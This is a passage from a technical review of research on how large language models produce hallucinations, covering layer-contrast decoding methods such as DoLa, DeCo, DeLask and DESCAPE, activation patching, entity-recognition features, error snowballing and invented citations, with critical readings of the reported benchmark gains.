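|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 39.1 | 44.1 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 50.0 | 53.8 | 53.8 |
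| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 51.3 | 54.5 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 78.7 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 42.8 | 47.8 | 50.1 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 31.0 | 35.8 | 38.2 |

On TriviaQA, the filter accounts for the whole gain. It never removes the most probable token, so it can only make a difference when the model samples tokens at random instead of always choosing the most probable one. The improvement in factual recall therefore seems to come from avoiding unlikely tokens, not from the trend across layers. Nevertheless, He and colleagues take the result for Qwen as evidence that DeLTa extracts more factual knowledge than filtering does.

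The trend did help on StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning. DeLTa beat the filter there by 3 to 6 points in all three models. On open-ended TruthfulQA, DeLTa raised the share of truthful and informative replies from 44.0% to 48.9% for Llama but lowered it from 53.8% to 47.0% for Mistral.

### DeCo: adding an earlier layer

DeCo makes the opposite correction. Wang, Chen and colleagues designed it for vision-language models after finding that true objects are often more probable than hallucinated ones between layers 20 and 28. At each step, DeCo takes the most probable tokens at the output and looks for the layer in this range where any of them reaches its highest probability. It then adds that layer's logits to the final ones:

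new logits = final logits + α · p_max · logits of the chosen layer

The factor p_max is the highest probability of any token at the chosen layer, so a layer where no token has a high probability has less influence. Suppose α is 0.6 and DeCo chooses the earlier layer in the version of the Washington example where "Olympia" was ahead at that layer. The earlier logits then get a weight of about 0.3, and "Olympia" overtakes "Seattle", with a probability of 0.54 against 0.35. In the original version, where "Olympia" rises late, the same operation makes the error worse by raising the probability of "Seattle" from 0.50 to 0.63.

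DoLa and DeCo should therefore help in different cases, but both improved results on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of the objects present that the model finds. All models in the table chose the most probable token at each step.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | DeCo |
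|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 80.0 | 83.4 | 84.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.5 | 72.8 | 77.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 82.2 | 83.2 | 86.7 |
| Qwen-VL | 85.2 | 85.8 | 86.3 |

A method can raise this score by correcting a general tendency to say "yes" or "no", without making any particular object easier to recognize, so a gain does not prove the idea behind the method. If every gain did, late layers would both complete the true answer and suppress it in all four models, which is possible because different questions may go wrong in different ways.

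Captions are a better test because the model has to name the objects itself. DeCo reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object for all four models, for example from 58.8% to 41.2% for InstructBLIP and from 45.0% to 37.8% for LLaVA-1.5. DoLa reduced it only for InstructBLIP, to 48.4%, and slightly increased it for the other three. With DeCo, hallucinated objects also made up a smaller share of all objects mentioned, so the captions didn't improve merely by naming fewer objects.

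Wang, Chen and colleagues also found that adding logits from layers 20 to 28 reduced hallucinations substantially, while adding them from layers 1 to 16 or 29 to 32 hardly reduced them. The weak effect of the last layers is to be expected, because their logits are usually close to the final ones, and adding a copy of the final logits can't change which token ranks first. In a separate test on 200 images, shifting the chosen layer at random by up to five places made hallucinations more common in all four models, though by less than a point in MiniGPT-4.

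These results support overwriting better than any other decoding results do, because the benefit depends on the layers where true objects had been ahead. But like Halawi and colleagues' early-exit results, they don't cover facts that the model has to recall from its parameters.

### Skipping layers that reverse the prediction

Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, weaken late layers in text-only models. When they removed layers from the second half of LLaMA3-8B, its accuracy on TruthfulQA improved for some of them. Their method, DeLask, tries to find such layers while the model is running. It uses the logit lens to obtain a distribution p_j at each layer j, then compares the latest change with the one before it:

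Δ_j = p_j − p_(j−1)

c_j = (Δ_j · Δ_(j−1)) / (‖Δ_j‖ ‖Δ_(j−1)‖)

The cosine c_j is 1 if the layer moves the prediction in the same direction as the previous layer did, and −1 if it exactly reverses that change. If c_j falls below a threshold, DeLask replaces the layer's vector with a blend:

x_j ← α · x_j + (1 − α) · x_(j−1)

The weight α is the sigmoid of β · c_j, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Stronger reversals give a layer less weight, but the effect is tiny at the best setting, β = 0.01, where α stays between 0.497 and 0.5 for every flagged layer. DeLask therefore roughly halves the contribution of each flagged layer, regardless of the reversal's strength. It does this from the middle of the stack upwards, excluding the last layer.

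The cosine also doesn't measure the size of a change. Suppose "Olympia" and "Seattle" share all the probability, and "Olympia" gains at layer 25 but loses at layers 26, 27 and 28. The cosine is −1 at layer 26 and 1 at layers 27 and 28, even if most of the loss happens at those last two layers. DeLask would flag only layer 26, where the decline starts. It would also flag layer 26 if the change there corrected an error.

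For LLaMA3-8B, DeLask raised the MC1 score on TruthfulQA from 39.7% to 41.7%, a gain of about 17 of the 817 questions. Scores rose by about one point on FACTOR and TriviaQA, half a point on GSM8K and 0.2 points on MMLU. Li and colleagues compared DeLask with DoLa and three other methods. On this model, DeLask scored highest or tied for highest on all nine measures, while DoLa did worse than ordinary decoding on every one.

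These gains are small, and the MC1 result is the best of nine settings that Li and colleagues tried on TruthfulQA itself. The other eight raised MC1 by between 0.2 and 1.4 points. In LLaMA3-8B, removing layers with strongly negative cosines also tended to improve accuracy on GSM8K and on ARC, a set of science questions, so the signal probably identifies some unhelpful layers. But GSM8K tests arithmetic reasoning, and better results there don't show that the skipped layers were replacing true facts with invented ones.

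### Why DoLa helps Qwen but hardly helps Llama

If DoLa works because late layers complete facts, it should help most in models where correct answers emerge late. In *MechLens*, Gao tested this on TruthfulQA and compared DoLa with contrastive activation addition (CAA). CAA computes the average difference between a model's vectors for truthful and untruthful prompts and adds it to the residual stream at chosen layers. The table gives MC1 as a proportion.

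| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2215 | 0.2778 | 0.2558 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1897 | 0.1934 | 0.2534 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.2044 | 0.2277 | 0.2705 |

DoLa gained 46 questions for Qwen but only three for Llama. Gao proposes that DoLa works better than CAA when more than about 80% of correct answers emerge only at the final layer, as in Qwen, and that CAA works better below this level. But this proposal is based on only three models, and the difference between the two methods on Qwen isn't statistically significant. The order of the models also fits the proposal poorly, because Mistral has by far the lowest share of answers that emerge only at the final layer, yet DoLa did worst relative to CAA on Llama.

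In Gao's experiment on Qwen, DoLa nearly always chose layer 0 or 1, with an average of 0.95, and its choice had almost no correlation with the layer at which the correct answer emerged. Chuang and colleagues had used validation to restrict DoLa to the upper layers on TruthfulQA. The two studies therefore used the same formula to make very different comparisons.

If layer 0 is the word embedding, as it is in DoLa's original numbering, its vector at the last position represents only the current token. After the word "is", DoLa would subtract the same log-probabilities whether the question was about Australia or the Eiffel Tower. Layer 1 can add only a little context. The gain on Qwen therefore can't come from factual information in the middle layers. Gao argues that it comes from the factual signal near the output. It may instead arise because the subtraction penalizes words that are common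 after the current one, which happens to favour TruthfulQA's correct answers.

There is little evidence that DoLa improves Qwen2.5-7B's recall in tests where the model writes its own answers. He et al. found that DoLa lowered the share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA from 64.1% to 62.9% with lower candidate layers and to 55.0% with upper ones. On TriviaQA, DoLa with lower layers scored 41.9%, compared with 39.1% for ordinary decoding and 44.1% for the filter alone.

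Another of Gao's experiments shows how easily MC1 can change. Scaling the output of Qwen's final normalization by 1.2 raised the score from 0.2179 to 0.2436. The scaling should multiply every logit by 1.2, which makes the model more confident but leaves the ranking of tokens the same at every step. MC1 can still change because it compares whole answers of different lengths.

Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and another has 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.245. If only two tokens are possible at each step, the scaling leaves 0.5 unchanged and raises 0.7 to about 0.73. The second answer now wins, by 0.27 to 0.25. The model has learned nothing new and would still choose the same token at every step. (Gao also reports that the scaling made slightly more answers emerge late, which uniform scaling shouldn't do, so the intervention may have had some other effect too.)

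Gao derived CAA's directions from 256 pairs of TruthfulQA prompts and then tested CAA on all 817 questions. The two sets probably overlap, which makes CAA's results less reliable. Both DoLa and CAA lowered MC1 for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, and Gao suggests that the two methods need new settings for instruction-tuned models.

### Testing one answer at a time

A change in benchmark score combines the answers a method corrects with the ones it spoils. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. In 30 of them, the right answer was still gaining probability at the final layer, and in another 20 it had ranked first at an earlier layer but then fallen behind. A method that strengthens late layers could correct some of the 30, and one that weakens them could correct some of the 20. Both would raise the score if they corrected more answers than they spoiled, so researchers need to intervene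 on a particular error to find out how it arose.

With the right controls, patching can test whether late layers overwrite a correct answer. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", while the logit lens ranks "Canberra" first at layer 20. The experimenter patches the layer-20 vector at the last position into a run on "The capital of Japan is". If that run outputs "Canberra", the result supports overwriting. If it outputs "Sydney", the wrong answer had probably formed by layer 20. If it still outputs "Tokyo", the test gives no evidence that the vector held a stable answer.

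The vector might instead carry only "Australia", and later layers might retrieve the capital. As a control, the experimenter could patch in the vector from "The currency of Australia is". If the result is again "Sydney", the country alone was enough to produce it. Vectors from questions about other countries, and random vectors of the same length, would show whether the patch makes "Sydney" more likely for some unrelated reason.

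Later layers could also overwrite "Canberra" again in the new run. To check, the experimenter could return to the original question and insert the layer-20 vector at layer 24, then at layer 28, so that fewer layers can act on it. If the model answers "Canberra" only when the vector skips layers 25 to 28, something in those layers normally displaces that answer. Zeroing their attention heads and MLPs one at a time could then identify the cause. Making the same edits on questions the model already answers correctly would show how often they turn a right answer into a wrong one.

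Patching only the layers where correct and hallucinated runs differ most can miss the component with the strongest effect on the output. In Pythia-1.4B, Gao found the largest differences between the vectors for correct and hallucinated answers in the last five layers. But when Gao disrupted the model's input and restored one MLP at a time, the first layer's MLP recovered the output best for all eight prompts tested.

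## When a fabrication is settled in the course of a completion

A lens or a patch works best on an answer like "Sydney", where one token can contain the whole error. An invented person, date or reference takes many tokens, and the model runs through all its layers again for each one. The fabrication could be settled before the model writes the first token, or it could form along the way as each token narrows the choice of the next.

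A fabrication can be settled in more than one sense. If a model always picks its most probable token, the prompt determines the entire reply, but the model need not represent the reply's last word in any form when it writes the first. It may also be settled that the model will give an answer before it is settled which answer it will give.

### What the first token leaves open

A logit-lens reading at the end of the prompt ranks only candidates for the next token. If "Adam" ranks first from layer 20 onwards, the model may go on to write either "Adam Smith" or "Adam Levine".

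In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) asked nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models short factual questions. At the first token of each answer, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin an accepted form of the correct answer. The total was at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of wrong answers, depending on the model. In about 80% of these cases, the first token fitted the correct answer and the reply went wrong afterwards. This happened in 610 of Llama-3.1-70B's 1,659 wrong answers (37%). A lens study that tracked only the first token would record the correct answer as present at the output in all 610.

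Yeom and colleagues take the high totals as a sign that the right answer was available to the model. But "Adam" counts in full towards "Adam Smith" even if the model was already going to produce "Adam Levine". The second token is more informative. In models with 70 billion parameters or more, its entropy was only about 0.05 when the reply stayed on an accepted name, and much higher when the reply departed from one. This suggests that several continuations were still possible after the first token of many wrong names.

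Sampling the same prompt repeatedly also shows when answers diverge. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) drew 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated. In 23 of the 25 prompts analysed step by step, the model's predictions in the correct and hallucinated runs differed clearly after one sampled token. The runs were identical until then, so the prompt set the odds of a hallucination, and the outcome depended on which token was sampled. Another 13 prompts always led to a hallucination. Nine of these asked about invented things, such as a "Krasnov Effect" in quantum mechanics. For these prompts, the model was nearly certain to make something up, but the labels don't show whether it made up the same thing each time.

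Akarlar also patched vectors between correct and hallucinated runs of the same prompt. At the most effective layers, a vector from a hallucinated run spoiled a correct one in 87.5% of trials, while the reverse patch repaired a hallucinated run in only 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that hallucinations are easy to enter and hard to leave. But sampling these prompts again gave a correct answer only 10.4% of the time. If most of the other samples were hallucinations, almost any disturbance would spoil correct runs more often than it repaired hallucinated ones, so the comparison needs a similar baseline for spoiled runs.

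### The decision to answer

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that something is settled in advance. The study tested Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a model's vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

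x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction, each a is its strength (zero for most directions), and b is a constant. At the last token of the entity's name, some directions were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. One of the unknown-entity directions responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", which are misspelled or altered versions of familiar names. The separation was strongest from about layer 9 of the 26 layers in Gemma 2 2B, and it appeared before the model began its answer.

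To test whether these directions affect the chat model's answers, Ferrando and colleagues added them to its residual stream while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction made the 2B model refuse almost every time. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model invented details about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. These results may exaggerate the directions' normal role, because the added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vectors. A second test avoided this problem by altering the weights so that no component could write to the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply.

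The "unknown" direction also weakened the attention that normally carries facts from the entity's name to the last position. It can therefore affect recall as well as refusal, but it doesn't supply the content of an answer, such as a birthplace or a film director. If a model fails to mark a name as unknown, that content must come from something else.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's MLPs with an approximation built from more interpretable features, traced how these features influenced one another, and tested those influences by changing features in the original model. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default when a user asks the assistant something. Unfamiliar names strengthen them, while features for known entities and known answers suppress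 them.

When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it can't find a record of him. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features, the model instead named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. The features therefore controlled whether the model answered but didn't specify a sport. The same model continued the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", which was probably an unassociated hallucination.

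The same division appears in an error that occurred naturally. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognized his name. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model refuse to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less familiar researcher, the model refused without any intervention.

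So recognizing Karpathy's name helped commit the model to answering, but the experiment doesn't show when the model settled on that title. Lindsey and colleagues describe the title as a plausible guess, based on Karpathy's association with deep learning, that the model made once it had committed to answering. The model could have retrieved the whole title, or started with "ImageNet" and continued with the best-known title that begins that way.

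The account of refusal is also incomplete. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to say which sport Michael Jordan plays. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an effect.

### Planning ahead and filling in

The same paper shows that a model can represent a specific word well before writing it. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed the ending and the words leading up to it. Across 25 poems, inserting features for a chosen word at the line break made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

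A logit lens at the line break might show only "His", the next token, and miss the plan for "rabbit", so a later word's absence from the reading doesn't show that it is undecided. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems. In the other half, either the method missed the plan or the model didn't make one. A rhyme also restricts the last word of a line much more than a question restricts an invented surname. The planning found in poems therefore doesn't show that models also plan fabricated facts.

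A citation example in the same paper shows how a model can fill in a detail from text it has already read. The model had to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, to get 1995, using the same features it uses for ordinary sums. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 with one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the answer changed to 1998.

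The year 1995 is correct, but the same mechanism would work with an invented volume number. If a model made up volume 41, it could calculate the year 2000 and produce a reference whose volume and year agree. That year could not be settled before the volume number unless the model had planned both.

### How one error leads to another

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues studied replies that start with a wrong answer and then defend it. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 500 yes-or-no questions each about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, although some questions take several steps to work out. For example, GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9685.

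In a new conversation, the researchers asked each model to check the false claims from its own explanations. ChatGPT recognized 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognized 87%. All the claims were false, so a general tendency to answer "No" could have raised these figures. Even so, missing knowledge alone doesn't account for many of the false claims. The models probably wouldn't have made them if they hadn't already written the wrong answer.

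Asking the models to think step by step before answering greatly reduced errors, and removed them on the senator questions. This supports the idea that the early "Yes" or "No" caused many of the errors, but mistakes in the reasoning could also lead to further mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues attribute snowballing to the models' training to continue text consistently. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) offers an explanation based on associations between sequences of words. In its example, mentioning "Lion King" strengthens the association with "Elton John", which makes a false continuation with his name more likely. In this explanation, the earlier words contribute directly to the later error, and the model doesn't need a plan to defend its earlier claims.

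Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured snowballing in longer texts. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model made fewer errors overall. After a supported claim, its rate of unsupported claims was 0.29, compared with 0.74 in the smallest model. The ratio implies that the larger model's rate rose to about 0.50 after an unsupported claim.

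Errors could cluster simply because some parts of a topic are more obscure than others. Chakrabarti found the same pattern in replies that contained both supported and unsupported claims, so it can't be explained by some topics being wholly easy and others wholly difficult. But difficulty could still vary within a reply, for example when it moves from a person's famous work to their obscure childhood.

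An intervention gives stronger evidence. Chakrabarti compared each model's next-token probabilities with those of a stronger model:

δ(x) = log p_model(x) − log p_stronger(x)

After the first fabrication, wherever disagreement was large, the method lowered the probability of tokens whose δ was far from the average, without changing the average. The rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the reply fell by 35% to 74% across six models. Applying the change only between one unsupported claim and the start of the next prevented 21% to 60% of the second fabrications.

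These later claims were therefore not settled when the first one appeared. The result is weaker evidence about the cause, because the method uses the stronger model's probabilities to choose which tokens to make less likely, and some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge. The paper's title is also easy to misread. In one set of long answers, the 32-billion-parameter model got worse faster than the smallest model but remained much more accurate. Its estimated share of unsupported claims rose from 11% at the start to about 28% at the end, while the smallest model's rose from 63% to about 72%.

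The model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, rose at the first unsupported claim and fell by half within one token, while its disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. A detector that relies on the model's own uncertainty may therefore flag the start of a fabrication but miss the claims built on it.

### A warning signal at individual tokens

*Look Before You Leap* tries to prevent snowballing by catching the first false token. Its signal measures how much a token depends on a span of middle MLP layers. The researchers zero the outputs of all MLPs in a window of layers and record how much the log-probability of the correct answer falls. They repeat this for other windows and keep the one with the largest effect. For any candidate token v, the signal is then

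δ(v) = log p(v) − log p_without(v)

where p_without is the probability with those MLPs zeroed. If zeroing them lowers a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.05, the signal is ln 10, or 2.3.

The signal rises at factual tokens and spikes more often at hallucinated ones, so the decoding method, DESCAPE, rewards moderate values and penalizes extreme ones. It adds 0.3 to a token's log-probability if the signal is between 0.5 and 3, and subtracts half of the excess if the signal is above 3. A small probe estimates the signal from one layer's vector and the candidate's embedding, which avoids running the model twice for every token. DESCAPE keeps five possible continuations at a time and compares their accumulated scores.

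Suppose the right answer, "Estonia", has a probability of 0.3 and a signal of 2, and a wrong answer, "Finland", has a probability of 0.5 and a signal of 5. "Finland" scores ln 0.5 − 1 = −1.69 and "Estonia" scores ln 0.3 + 0.3 = −0.90, so "Estonia" moves ahead. If the signals were swapped, the method would strengthen the error.

On FActScore, which checks the individual facts in generated biographies, DESCAPE raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 47.1 to 67.2. Searching over several continuations without the signal scored 44.9, so the search alone doesn't explain the gain. But Mistral-7B improved only from 47.0 to 47.9, and Qwen2.5-7B from 40.7 to 40.8. On TruthfulQA, the combined score for truthful and informative answers improved in all three models. In Llama, the improvement came entirely from more informative answers, as the share of truthful ones fell slightly.

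The probe's estimate also gave slightly better combined scores than the measured signal in all three models. If the improvement came only from measuring dependence on the middle layers, the measured signal should do at least as well. So the probe may have learned something else useful for choosing tokens.

The signal relates to a candidate for the next token, and the method acts just before the model writes that token. The method's success in long biographies suggests that some errors can still be avoided at that point, at least in Llama, but it doesn't show whether the model had already prepared the false name several tokens earlier.

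### Inventing a reference

References are useful for this question because their parts can be checked separately. For *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine models produce about 108,000 references on computer science topics. When asked for 15 references at a time, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 40% of titles and 41% of years right, but only 13% of author lists.

The parts of a reference are often right or wrong together. When the same model produced five references at a time, the accuracies for author, title, year, venue and DOI (a unique identifier for a publication) were 16%, 46%, 43%, 40% and 55%. All five parts were correct in 10.5% of references, compared with the roughly 0.7% expected if the parts were independent. The model may sometimes recall a paper as a whole, but a correct title could also help it produce the right authors and year.

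Entirely invented references are also common. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Ansari of 100 hallucinated citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, which found that 66% were total fabrications and all 100 had errors in several parts. Another common pattern, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), is a real author's name with an invented title. We would expect this combination if a model retrieves a familiar name first and then writes a title to suit it, although a checker sees only the finished citation, not how the model produced it.

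Suppose a user asks for a study of sleep and memory in honeybees, and the model invents this reference: "Halvorsen, K. (2014). Sleep loss impairs route memory in honeybees." The table shows what the model could have computed before starting its reply and what it could draw from the words it had already written. The tokens are illustrative.

| Next part | Possible preparation from the question | Possible help from words already written |
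|---|---|---|
| Hal | A surname is needed, perhaps one common in the field | None yet |
| vors, en | Only if the model planned the whole surname | "Hal" narrows the choice, and "Halvors" nearly fixes the ending |
| K. | An initial is needed | The surname may suggest a known person |
| 2014 | A range of plausible years for the topic | The author may suggest a period |
| Sleep loss | The topic | The citation format calls for a title |
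| impairs | A likely finding | "Sleep loss" calls for an effect |
| route memory | "Memory" | "Impairs" calls for an object |
| in honeybees | The species | The unfinished title leaves room for it |

Suppose the three tokens of the surname have probabilities of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.98, each given the tokens before it. Before the model writes the first token, the whole surname has a probability of 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.98, or about 2%. Once the first two tokens are written, the last one, "en", is almost certain. A detector that uses only the probability of "en" would therefore measure high confidence, although the model could still have written many other surnames two tokens earlier.

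The title is different because the question supplies most of its content, so the model could have a rough version ready before it writes "Hal", even though the title comes last. No word in the title is false by itself. The reference is false because no such paper exists, so there may be no single token at which the fabrication begins.

Chen and colleagues trained probes on the tokens of each part of the finished reference. Probes tested on the same part they were trained on had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92, but those tested on a different part scored only 0.46 to 0.59, close to guessing. If the model carried one strong signal that the whole reference was invented, we might expect the probes to transfer better. A shared signal could still exist, though, because the probes were trained on different kinds of text and a reference can have a correct title but wrong authors.

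They also looked for neurons linked to errors in each part of a reference. Completely suppressing the 78 neurons linked to author errors raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7% in a test of about 100 references. Amplifying the title neurons fourfold lowered title accuracy from 76.3% to 4.7% and author accuracy from 17.5% to zero. The wrong titles may have led to wrong authors, or, since the amplification was not limited to the title, it may have disrupted the authors directly.

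Citation style made almost no difference to accuracy, but Chen and colleagues required the same structured fields for every style, so they did not test whether writing the author first changes the title. An experimenter could test this by replacing "Halvorsen" with "Tanaka" and letting the model continue many times for each name. If the titles stayed much the same, they probably came from the question. If the years or titles changed with the name, at least those parts depended on what the model had already written.
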